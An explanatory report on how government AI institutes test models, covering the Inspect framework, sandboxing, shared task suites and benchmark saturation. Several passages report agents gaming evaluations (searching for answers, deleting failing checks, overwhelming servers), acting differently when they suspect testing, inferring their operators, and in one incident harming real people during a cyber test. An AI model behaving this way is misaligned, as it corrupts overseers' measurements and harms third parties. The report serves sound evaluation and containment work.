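# Shared open-source tools and joint testing of AI models by governments

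## Why governments test AI models and where their work overlaps

An evaluation of an AI model consists of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the model's answers. The companies that build advanced models run evaluations before release. Since November 2023, several governments have built up public bodies that do the same. These include the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the European Union's AI Office. "Institute" here means any of these bodies.

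In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the UK's AI Security Institute gave several reasons for governments to test models that developers already test. An outside tester can check a company's claims without a stake in the answer, ministers can learn from repeated tests how fast risky abilities are growing, and a state body can build national-security information into its tasks. The institute did not treat a good result as certifying that a system is safe, because it thought the science was too young to support that assurance. It was also cautious because a test can show that a model is able to do a dangerous task, but a failure does not show that it is unable, since the testers may have prompted it badly.

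Britain is usually credited with originating the AI safety institute. Its government announced a taskforce on AI models in April 2023, which became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in February 2025. The United States also announced an institute in November 2023, and Japan founded one in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared these three and found that each was a technical body inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Such an institute can test a model and publish its findings, but it cannot fine the developer or keep the model off the market. The EU AI Office is an exception because it also enforces the EU's AI Act, as the Centre for Future Generations pointed out in *The AI Safety Institute Network*.

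Budgets are very uneven. Araujo and colleagues put the American institute's funding at $10 million for 2024/2025 and its staff at around a dozen. The UK's AI Security Institute now reports funding of £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff.

### One evaluation from question to result

An institute pays fixed costs, such as writing software, once, and recurring costs, such as computing and expert review, for each model it tests. If the fixed cost is F and the recurring cost is R per model, testing m models costs F + mR in total, or F/m + R per model. With the same F, an institute that tests two models a year pays fifteen times as much in fixed costs per model as one that tests thirty.

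Whether a second country could use the same work is a separate matter.

| Step | Same in every country? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to measure | Mostly; languages, laws and threats differ | Fixed |
| Obtain access to the model | No, each institute deals with the developer | Recurring |
| Write or borrow tasks | Mostly | Fixed, until the tasks wear out |
| Set up a sandbox | Yes | Fixed for the software, recurring for machine time |
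| Elicit | Yes, for the same model and purpose | Recurring |
| Run | Yes, for the same model and purpose | Recurring |
| Score | Yes, apart from local languages | Fixed for the scoring rules, recurring for applying them |
| Check the transcripts | Yes, apart from local languages | Recurring |
| Report | Format yes, conclusions no | Recurring |

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model could help an inexperienced person break into a company's computers. That question is too vague to test. In their joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), the institutes of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tell evaluators to decide first why they are testing, then to define the ability precisely, and then to justify the claim that their tasks measure it. The UK institute adds that if the worry is an unskilled attacker, the prompts should read like those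 of an unskilled attacker, and may even come from recorded conversations with such people. It also found that performance varies greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so poor performance in one area is weak evidence about the others.

Most of this thinking carries over between countries, because a break-in works the same way in Nairobi as in Ottawa. The main exception is language. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the members of the Network agreed that a model's safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use it. Testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Swahili, for example, requires Swahili speakers.

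The institute also needs access to the model. If the model is on general sale, this takes little more than an account and a budget. Before release, the institute needs the developer's consent and more than a connection to the finished product. In 2024 the UK institute asked for a version of the model without its trained refusals, the means to switch off other safeguards and train the model further, and regular talks with the developer's own testers. Without these, a tester can conclude that a model lacks an ability when a safeguard is blocking it. The institute also had to protect what it received, using code names for each company and exercise and lists of the staff who could see the material.

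No institute is guaranteed access to companies' new models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) noted in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has no legal power to compel access and depends on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026, Kelly relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. Even the best-funded testing tools in the world are of no use without a model to test, and copying them gives a country no better claim to access.

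The institute then needs tasks, which it can borrow or write. The Network advises most evaluators to begin by surveying what is already public. The institute needs to check borrowed tasks, because some are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between current models, and others have leaked into the models' training data, which inflates scores. For the break-in example, the institute might write its own "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden item, the flag, in a target computer system. Once experts have designed a challenge, it can be reused to test every later model.

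Much of this spending happens before any model arrives. Developers leave little time before a release, so the UK institute designs and reviews its evaluations and drafts the form of the report in advance. Another institute could in principle reuse this work. However, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* warns that some question sets, for instance on biological weapons or cyberattacks, are too dangerous to publish, and would allow sharing them only with vetted recipients who have a legitimate need.

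A model that attempts a capture-the-flag challenge works as an agent: it runs in a loop, choosing and using tools such as a command line, until it finishes or gives up. Some of the code it runs will be attack code, so the AI Security Institute confines it to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that keeps it from affecting anything outside. Duplicated work on the infrastructure for such tests has been especially wasteful. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, which the institute published in June 2026, describes the infrastructure around evaluations as largely undocumented and "developed from scratch by every team that attempts serious evaluation". To reduce this duplication, Britain gives its tools away, mainly Inspect, an evaluation framework. This software sends tasks to a model, runs the model's tools, scores the output and keeps the record.

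Work on the particular model begins with elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what the model can do. A model may fail a task it is able to do because the instructions were unclear or because it refused to try. But testers who adjust their prompts on the same tasks whose results they later report will overstate the model's ability. The Network's guidance therefore recommends three separate groups of tasks, as a rule of thumb: two to five for a first look, 70 to 80% for tuning, and 20 to 30% kept unseen until the final run. A prompt that suits one model can hold another back, so much of this work must be repeated with every release, and two institutes that test the same model for the same purpose will duplicate it.

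Testers do several small runs before the full one to catch faults at low cost. They repeat each task because a model may solve it on one attempt and fail on the next. A hundred tasks with five attempts each make 500 attempts, and an agent may call the model many times per attempt. An institute short of money could cut the computing it allows per attempt, but that would change the results. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in mid-2026 that raising the usual computing limits changes both the measured ability of agents and how fast they appear to improve.

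Scoring a capture-the-flag challenge is simple because the agent either finds the flag or does not. Scoring open-ended answers requires marking rules from subject experts and, usually, a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's output. Testers can reuse the marking rules for later models. They still have to compare a sample of the judge model's marks with those of human experts for each new model, because a sample from last year's model is weak evidence of how well the judge model marks this year's.

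A score can also be wrong in ways that no marking rule catches. Models search for the answers online, find solution files that someone left in the sandbox, or delete the checks that their own code is failing. Some behave differently when the wording suggests that they are being tested. Staff look for these problems in transcripts, which are full records of what the model received, wrote and did. They use other models to scan the transcripts they have no time to read, and those models' findings need to be checked against those of human readers. Shared software speeds up the search, but staff still have to read transcripts themselves.

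The last step is to report the results. Under the Canadian guidance, a report should state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest. The uncertainty matters whenever two countries compare results. In the guidance's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74 to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. The guidance also recommends giving the public the least detail, trusted bodies such as other governments more, and the developer a full account of weaknesses. Institutes can agree on a template for these reports, but each country must decide what a result means under its own law.

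The work from elicitation onwards takes time with every model. In 2024 the UK institute allowed one to two weeks for a light, automated round, including reporting. Tests with manual work took another one to two weeks, and the deepest tests, with full teams of experts, took several weeks. The French institute advises evaluators with little money to work out first what decision the test will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only where a signal appears, according to the AI Security Institute's summary in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

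### How the institutes came to work together

Governments noticed early that their work overlapped. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Its proposed steps included creating evaluations and data sets together and sharing technical resources. It also stated an ambition to form an international network.

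The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the same ten members it has today: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) records that Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not become members in their own right, while Kenya became a member without having signed. The U.S. Department of Commerce called the gathering a "technical-level working meeting", and the members brought the findings of a first joint test.

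In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, described itself as a forum for technical expertise and set out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development, partly by sharing tools with them. The wording is loose throughout. Members "plan" to do things, their work "may include" joint tests, and they will share results "as appropriate". The statement gives the Network no regulatory power, so it cannot order a developer to hand over a model or require a member to run a test or accept another member's result. Any legal power a member has comes from its own laws.

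The members met again in San Diego in December 2025, with the American institute as host, and dropped the word "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a refocusing on the science of measurement and announced that Britain would act as coordinator, a role it has held through 2026. The first product was the guidance of July 2026, which the members completed around a meeting in Seoul. It covers less than its title suggests. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), lists what it omits, including how to build new evaluations, how to interpret results, and how to test agents, which the members intend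 to take up next. Some members also cooperate in pairs. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

If ten governments each build the same test, nine of them pay for something that already exists. They could build the tasks, sandbox software and marking rules once and copy them at little expense. Even with free software, though, ten institutes that examine the same model repeat most of the work of eliciting its capabilities, running the tests and reading the transcripts. To avoid this, they have to divide the work or rely on one another's results, which requires trust as well as code.

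The difference matters most to a small state, meaning a country with no leading AI developer on its territory and a small budget for testing. Such a country can ban models that give usable help with cyberattacks, but to enforce the ban, its regulator needs evidence about particular models and the legal means to act on it. The regulator may be unable to pay for that evidence alone. How much of it could pooled testing supply, and would that be enough to let a small state enforce rules it otherwise couldn't afford to?

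## How Inspect and the infrastructure around it work

Software is easier to give away than anything else an institute needs for testing. Britain released Inspect on 10 May 2024, eleven days before the Seoul summit. In *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), the UK government called it the first AI safety testing platform that a state-backed body had released for wider use, and expected it to lead to a consistent approach to testing worldwide. Ian Hogarth, then chair of the AI Safety Institute, wrote in its *Fourth progress report* (2024) that AI needs coordination across borders and institutions, and that open source could be one way to get it.

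Inspect is released under the MIT licence, according to *Inspect*, its entry in the software index ecosyste.ms. The licence lets anyone use, change and share the code for free if they keep the copyright notice, so a government can install Inspect without asking Britain for permission.

### The parts of an Inspect evaluation

Inspect is a library for the programming language Python. The AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* builds every evaluation from a dataset of questions, a solver that produces answers and a scorer that marks them. These three parts make up a "Task", and a single question or challenge is a "sample".

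Each sample has an input, which goes to the model, and a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for marking. One of the tutorial's datasets includes a question about how to store passwords securely, and the target mentions strong hashing, which scrambles passwords so that a thief cannot read them. Testers can load samples from ordinary data files or from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models. If a dataset's column names differ from Inspect's, the tester writes a few lines of code to match them.

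The solver covers everything between the question and the final answer. The simplest one passes the prompt to the model and collects the reply. *Inspect*, the front page of the AI Security Institute's documentation, gives a longer example based on the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether a person understands that somebody else can hold a false belief. The example chains three solvers. The first asks the model to reason step by step, the second collects an answer, and the third has the model criticise and revise it. Testers do much of their elicitation in the solver. According to *inspect_ai*, the institute's reference for programmers, they can specify a different solver when they start a run, which lets them compare ways of prompting without changing the questions.

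Scorers range from a plain text comparison to a judge model. Text comparison fails when a correct answer is written differently from the expected one, so it would mark 3+2x wrong if the expected answer were 2x+3. For a set of mathematics problems, the AI Security Institute writes a scorer that uses a model to check whether the two expressions are equivalent. By default, the model under test marks its own answers, but testers can name another judge. If two institutes run the same file with different judges, they are applying different marking rules.

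The tester names the model in the command that starts the run, and Inspect sends the prompts in the format the model's provider requires. To move a test from an OpenAI model to one from Anthropic, Google or Mistral, the tester changes part of that command and supplies a key to an account with the new provider. Inspect also works with models hosted on several cloud services, and with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, running on the tester's own machines. Without a framework, each institute would have to write these connections itself and revise them whenever a provider changed its interface.

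### A capture-the-flag challenge from start to finish

Take again the institute that wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a company's computers. It has designed some capture-the-flag challenges and wants to run them on a new model. Apart from a few lines that load the components, the tester's file could look like this, adapted from an example in the tutorial:

```python
@task
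def break_in():
    return Task(
        sandbox="docker",
        dataset=json_dataset("company_servers.json"),
        solver=react(prompt=INSTRUCTIONS, attempts=3,
                     tools=[python(), bash()]),
        message_limit=30,
        scorer=includes(),
    )
```

The tester writes this file, the instructions to the model, and the challenges. Each challenge consists of a prompt, the files for the target machine, and the flag. Everything else named in the listing comes with Inspect.

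Suppose the flag in one challenge is in a folder that only the administrator can open, and an old backup file contains the administrator's password. When the run starts, Inspect creates a Docker container, an isolated Linux environment that starts in seconds and can be deleted afterwards. It copies the challenge files into the container and sends the model the instructions, the prompt and a description of the two tools: a command line (`bash`) and a way to run Python code.

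The model replies with a command to list the files. Inspect runs it in the container and sends back the result. With further commands, the model opens the backup, finds the password, opens the administrator's folder and then submits the flag. The `react` component manages this loop of thinking, calling a tool and reading the result. `includes` then checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag.

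Two numbers in the file affect the score. Setting `attempts` to 3 lets the model submit up to three answers in the same run, trying again after a wrong one. If each submission had an independent 40% chance of being right, the model would solve 40% of the challenges with one submission and about 78% (1 − 0.6³) with three. The message limit ends a run after 30 messages. Each request and its result use two messages, so the model gets about fourteen turns. A challenge that needs twenty turns will count as a failure however able the model is. Testers can also cap the time, the cost or the number of tokens (the fragments of text that providers count to measure and charge for use).

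Only the model's commands run inside the sandbox. The model runs wherever its provider hosts it, and Inspect sits outside the sandbox and passes commands in. The institute explained this choice in August 2025, when it released *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. With this arrangement, nothing happens in the sandbox unless Inspect starts it, and testers can swap one kind of sandbox for another without rewriting the agent. An agent might still plant something in the sandbox that attacks Inspect's own code, and the institute said it was working on defences against this.

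Instead of building their own agent, testers can use a companion package, Inspect SWE, to run commercial coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI inside the sandbox. The commercial agent takes the place of `react` in the listing. This helps testers find out what an attacker could do with a product already on sale. Inspect also lets a human attempt the same challenge in the same environment, so testers can compare the model's performance with a person's.

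The listing takes minutes to write. The file of challenges takes much more work, because somebody has to build a believable company server with a weakness that is neither obvious nor impossible to find, and then check that the challenge can be solved. An institute that uses Inspect doesn't have to do the engineering around its tests, but it still has to find the content, either from its own experts or from the ready-made evaluations that come with the framework.

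### What a second institute can do with the log

Every run produces a log that records the model, the settings and the overall result, as well as the input, target, score, timing and transcript for each sample. Inspect displays logs in a web browser and can turn them into tables for statistical analysis.

Because all Inspect users produce logs in the same format, a second institute can rescore the answers without rerunning the model being tested. Suppose one institute ran an agent 500 times and scored the runs with a judge model that its partner considers too lenient. The partner can give the 500 transcripts to a stricter judge. At one call per transcript, this takes 500 model calls, whereas repeating the runs at fourteen turns each could take 7,000 and would also require sandboxes. Rescoring a capture-the-flag challenge needs no model, since a program can search for the flag.

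The partner can also look for problems that the score doesn't show. Inspect Scout, a companion package, has a judge model answer a question about every transcript, such as whether the model refused to help, the example used in the tutorial. If a model solved 60 of 100 challenges and refused 15 of the others, its true ability could be anywhere from 60 to 75%, but an institute that saw only the score would not know this. In October 2026 the institute added *Transect* (2026), a free tool that turns a long agent transcript into an interactive report. Reviewers can use the report to check the passages behind a finding and how the automated analysis reached it.

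A log cannot show what the model would have done with a better prompt, more turns or different tools, so an institute that doubts the elicitation has to pay to run the test again. A log also contains the test questions, which makes it too dangerous to publish if the questions are.

A log also doesn't prove that its contents are accurate. It is a file on the first institute's computer, and the AI Security Institute's command reference for Inspect includes commands to write and convert logs as well as read them. The AI Security Institute's list of recent changes to Inspect includes a fix for agent commands that could be missing from the transcript, and another for samples that went missing when somebody read a log. A further change stops Inspect from loading files named in a log when a user recomputes or edits the log, which makes it safer to work on logs from outside. A partner who audits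 a run therefore needs to know which version of Inspect produced the log, and has to trust that the first institute handed over all of it.

### The five layers of the Engineering Playbook

A researcher can run the listing above on a laptop, but an institute needs much more infrastructure to test many models at once, some of which are confidential and some of which write attack code. The AI Security Institute's Engineering Playbook (June 2026) describes the institute's own infrastructure in five layers. Users can adopt a single layer or use all five as a plan for what the institute calls "building their own AISI".

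The AI Security Institute published its code only where it could, and the Playbook links to code where it is available. When the institute announced the Playbook, it named open tools for the first two layers and described the other three without naming any. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates advanced models, has its own open platform that does some of the same work.

| Layer | Purpose | Open code | Still to buy or staff |
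|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Build tests, run them and keep the logs | Inspect, Inspect Scout, Transect | Model use, subject experts, transcript readers |
| Isolate | Contain agents and the code they run | Plugins for Docker, Kubernetes and Proxmox | Machines, security engineers, live monitoring |
| Connect | Control and record calls to model providers | None named in the announcement | Provider accounts, staff to manage them |
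| Run | Give researchers machines, data and computing | None named in the announcement; METR's platform | Cloud services, platform engineers |
| Scale | Host the largest open-weight models | None named in the announcement; Inspect works with free hosting software | Specialised chips, engineers to run them |

Free software helps most in the **Evaluate** layer, where it even reduces some of the cost of each new test. Inspect can store a model's replies, so that users don't pay twice for an identical request, and it can resume an interrupted set of runs where it stopped. In 2026 the institute also released optstop, a tool listed in its *Updates on AISI's work*. Optstop keeps running a test where the result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. The institute still pays for every run it makes, but stopping early can save a lot of money because the margin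 of error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many.

**Isolate** offers three sandbox plugins of different strengths. The Docker plugin is the easiest to start with and can combine several containers. The plugin for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines, suits more complex environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes. The Proxmox plugin, for high-risk tests, uses virtual machines, which imitate whole computers and separate the agent more strongly from the machine they run on. The AI Security Institute built these plugins because existing sandboxes were too limited. Some, for example, could run Python code safely but gave the agent no access to files or the internet.

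The institute published a protocol with the plugins to help testers choose among them. It asks testers to consider separately which tools the agent may use, how strongly the sandbox protects the host machine, and what the agent can reach over the network. Senior staff and technical leads then decide case by case, because a stricter sandbox can make a test less realistic.

One such decision went badly wrong for the institute itself. It gave agents internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation, because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. The institute reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what it did before resuming most of its testing about two months later.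 The institute tightened control of internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed the tests and their environments. Several of its teams worked on these changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

By then, the institute's own sandbox plugins had been public for a year. A small testing body that downloads the same code gets the containers but not the staff who noticed the problem, stopped the tests and rebuilt the controls. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, gives an idea of what such a body has to provide for itself. Before a risky test, the body should work out how an agent could misuse its tools and permissions. Any passwords or keys the agent receives should expire quickly, and staff should rehearse an emergency shutdown. The guidance also warns against relying only on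 instructions to the model or on the model's built-in safeguards. This warning is especially relevant to capability tests, because testers often switch those safeguards off.

Containment also has to keep information in. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can work out where it is running may also be able to detect that it is being tested.

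**Connect** is a layer between researchers and the companies whose models they call. It gives the organisation a record of the calls and control over their cost. If twenty researchers each held their own key to a provider's service instead, nobody could easily see who sent what to which model, or stop a faulty script from spending a month's budget overnight. The record matters most with confidential models, because the developer may want to know who had access. The organisation still has to get an account with each company and pay for its use.

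**Run** is the platform researchers use every day. It provides the machine, the data, the computing power and a way to turn a finished tool into something colleagues can use. Most of this is ordinary cloud services, which any government can rent, but somebody has to configure them and keep them secure. In July 2026 the institute's engineers described using advanced models to search the platform for configuration mistakes. A country that copied the design would have to keep checking its own copy for such mistakes.

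**Scale** concerns open-weight models that are too large for ordinary machines. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, for example, has 5,448 specialised chips in 1,362 units of four, and each unit has around 864 gigabytes of memory, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes before it processes any text, so it would need at least two of these units, or eight chips. A small state could easily afford to rent eight chips for a few weeks, but the cost rises when testers want hundreds of long agent runs at once.

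An institute that tests only commercial models through their providers can leave this layer out. It is useful when testers want to retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, or when they do not want to send sensitive questions to an outside company.

### Moonshot

In 2024, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit set up by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, released another free framework, Moonshot. It is mainly for companies that build products on language models and want to check them before launch. Moonshot combines ready-made benchmarks with red-teaming, in which people or automated programs try to provoke harmful or unwanted answers. Users can do much of this through a web page, whereas building a new test in Inspect requires writing Python.

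Moonshot suits a firm or regulator that wants to examine a finished application, such as a bank's chatbot, without a team of programmers. Inspect suits researchers who want to find the limits of a model's abilities, particularly when it acts as an agent in a sandbox. The Network has used both in its joint tests, so its members have had to ask whether differences in results come from the model or the framework.

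### Who uses Inspect, and whether it saves them money

By June 2026 more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's main code, according to the AI Security Institute. That suggests an active project, but it is a poor measure of use, because most users of any open-source program contribute nothing, and one contributor may have written a major component while another corrected a spelling mistake. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect and founded Meridian Labs, a company that works on related tools, said that "hundreds of users" had contributed and many organisations had adopted it, but did not name the organisations.

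The most informative case of adoption is Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo had spent about a year developing its own framework and had run tens of thousands of samples with it. *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (November 2024) announced that, after a three-month trial of the British framework, Apollo would retire its own and build all new evaluations on Inspect. Because Apollo already had a working alternative, its switch is better evidence of Inspect's quality than a download by someone who had none.

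Apollo gave two reasons. Everyone who tests agents has to solve problems such as building secure sandboxes, and Apollo preferred to help solve them once. It had also found it "quite painful" to convert its evaluations for partners who used other software, and hoped that the field would settle on Inspect as a standard for sharing. A shared standard saves more work as more organisations use it. If five organisations each use their own framework, ten pairs have to convert tests for each other, and a common framework removes that work.

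METR built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect. Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of its technical staff, called Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations and said that METR also contributes code to it. Even with skilled engineers, METR had to build this platform before it could run larger and more complex tests with Inspect. The Playbook, which came out later, might have shortened that work.

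There is less evidence of use by governments. The AI Security Institute said in 2026 that other government institutions had adopted Inspect and the sandbox tools for their own evaluations, but it did not name them. A year earlier, it said it had helped the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, along with METR and Apollo, to adopt the sandbox plugins. The plugins work within Inspect, so the American center must have been using at least part of the framework too. The institute also reported that Britain demonstrated the Playbook to the other members of the Network at their meeting in Seoul in July 2026, but a demonstration does not show that anyone installed it.

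Independent confirmation is scarce as well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count adoption by safety non-profits around the world among the British institute's successes, but the source they link to is the institute's own announcement of the Playbook. The experience of the named users also doesn't show how a small state's regulator with three technical staff would manage, because the United States has a large pool of AI engineers to draw on, and METR and Apollo do little except test models.

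None of these users has put a figure on the money saved. Apollo came closest when it said that Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves". That is an estimate of labour avoided, and it is believable because Apollo had already built a framework. To calculate the saving, one would have to subtract the three-month trial, the time staff spent learning Inspect and the work of moving old evaluations across, and know whether Apollo would have built those features at all. An institute starting from nothing avoids some of this work because it has no old framework to abandon, but it needs more help to get the free software running.

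## Shared task suites and how they wear out

An institute that does not want to write its own tasks for Inspect can download a task suite, a collection of ready-made evaluations. A suite is as easy to copy as the software, but it can stop being useful within a couple of years because models improve and the answers spread.

### What it takes to write a task

GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions written by experts with PhD-level training. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the set includes only questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The experts' answers confirm the answer key, and the non-experts' failures provide a human baseline, without which testers couldn't tell whether a high score requires specialist knowledge. The team that built the set also spent time on questions that failed this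 check.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the test results below appear under the old name.

Tests of agents also need target systems, such as the company server in the break-in example. The UK's AI Security Institute found that people writing these tests were spending their time on set-up code instead of the target systems. It released Inspect Cyber, a free package that standardises this set-up.

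Running the finished tasks can cost much less than writing them. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) limited each attempt at a capture-the-flag challenge to a weighted count of one million tokens. If DeepSeek billed all of them at its output price, the highest it charges, an attempt would cost $3.48, and one pass through CAISI's 285 challenges would cost about $990. If an expert paid $500 a day needed one day to build and check each challenge, writing the suite would cost $142,500, as much as 144 passes. More expensive models and repeated attempts narrow the gap, but each challenge probably takes more than a day to build and check.

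CAISI avoided most of this expense by taking its challenges from a cybersecurity platform at Arizona State University. Few subjects have so much existing material. Where there is none, a country that borrows a suite avoids the largest fixed cost of testing.

### How Inspect Evals checks and repairs its tests

Britain's main contribution is Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for the Inspect framework. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* presented it as joint work with Arcadia Impact, which runs AI safety projects, and Canada's Vector Institute. The collection had just over 70 evaluations in July 2025, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), and more than 120 by May 2026. Some contain several tasks, which probably explains why the AI Security Institute refers to more than 200 evaluations.

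The shared task suites cover coding, mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge, cybersecurity and safeguards. One evaluation checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie. Another gives agents prompts meant to make them leak data or break their operator's rules. Most of the material began as academic research, and institutes that download it have to find out which parts they can trust.

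Until May 2026, the maintainers reviewed the code of each new evaluation before adding it. According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, they preferred tests from established sources that were still hard for leading models, and they expected published results for at least one leading model. They could use those results to catch errors in the conversion. If the original researchers had reported 60% for a model and the Inspect version gave it 40%, the Inspect version was probably wrong.

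The maintainers also left two families of cybersecurity tasks out of Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4* because the tasks could not produce a meaningful score. In one, the prototype returned made-up replies to the model's commands instead of running them on a real target. In the other, the model had to repair software, but the test could not confirm that the repair worked.

As the collection grew, thorough review slowed contributors down, and a change that one evaluation needed could break another. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that since 8 May 2026, contributors have kept new evaluations in their own repositories and submitted a short file that adds a link to them in the catalogue. The four conditions for a listing are technical, such as using a fixed version of any outside files, and none covers whether the answer key is right. Most quality checks now inform users without blocking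 a submission. The new system should bring in more tests, but it leaves each institute to judge whether a test is sound.

Generality Labs, the London non-profit that now maintains the collection, still repairs the older evaluations it hosts. Under the policy in its *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, a user who finds a fault reports it and uploads the logs of runs that show it. An approved contributor writes the correction and tests it on a few samples. A language model reviews the change, and then a person does. If the correction could alter scores, the contributor gives the evaluation a new version number. Institutes comparing results therefore need to check that they ran the same version.

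Free tests can still take a lot of staff time. In Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a 2025 funding request, the maintainers summarised complaints from users, including six staff at the British institute and two at CAISI. Users who did not trust an evaluation ran their own checks, so several teams did the same work. Some evaluations crashed, while others kept running with a badly configured tool, which can make a model look less able than it is. An update to Hugging Face's software stopped some evaluations from working.

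Weak scoring rules can make a model look more able than it is. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's records for successes that models had not earned. Models had looked up the solution online in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench tests whether models can exploit known software flaws, but at least 4.8% of its runs were scored as successes because the model overwhelmed the target server instead of using the flaw.

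The developers of CVE-Bench closed loopholes of this kind in a new version. But the copy in Inspect Evals had branched off from the original, which has changed since, according to Inspect Evals' *CVEBench*. A copy may therefore still contain faults that the developers have fixed in the original. Members of the Network also found faulty tasks in their third joint exercise.

### Government suites that others can build on

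Britain and the United States already build on each other's work. The Inspect Evals version of *Cybench* adapts 39 of the original suite's 40 challenges for Inspect and omits the other because of its licence. A staff member at the British institute, quoted by Arcadia Impact, said that CAISI based its own Cybench on this public version. CAISI also used the British implementation of FrontierScience, a set of science problems, in its July 2026 assessment.

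The U.S. AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, also published code called AgentDojo-Inspect, which tests whether an attacker can take over an agent by hiding instructions in the data it reads. Researchers at ETH Zurich in Switzerland wrote the original AgentDojo, which the American institute extended and connected to Britain's Inspect.

CAISI's main open suite for cybersecurity is CTF-Archive, the set of 285 challenges from Arizona State. CAISI ran the suite with the standard agent that comes with Inspect, and it published the token limit and the scores. A small state's regulator could therefore test one new model under the same conditions and compare it with the American results, without paying to run the older models again. But the regulator can't count on CAISI to keep publishing new scores. By November 2026 the center had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff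 at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

### Saturation

A suite is saturated when every strong model scores near the top. The formula that CAISI uses to rate models makes the problem easy to see. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

When a model's ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, the model succeeds half the time, and one more unit of ability raises its success rate from 50% to 73%. When θ is already four units above δ, the same gain raises the rate only from 98.2% to 99.3%. On a test of 100 such tasks, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so testers cannot tell this 1.1-point improvement from chance.

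CAISI's assessment of July 2026 includes examples of saturated tests and of tests that still separate the models. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 97.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81.0 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 75.3 | 73.6 |
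| PortBench (software) | No | 78.0 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 41.7 | 43.8 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (cybersecurity) | Yes | 70.5 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) |

OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the best and worst models are less than one problem apart. CAISI still included the test in July, but by then the scores were too close to rank these five models. On CTF-Archive, the same models' scores spanned almost 40 points.

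Cybench shows how quickly a test can age. When NIST compared the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking with other models, Cybench still separated the models well, with scores from 16.7% for DeepSeek R1 to 73.5% for GPT-5. By July 2026, CAISI had moved Cybench to a list of "historical" benchmarks, which it uses only to chart progress over time.

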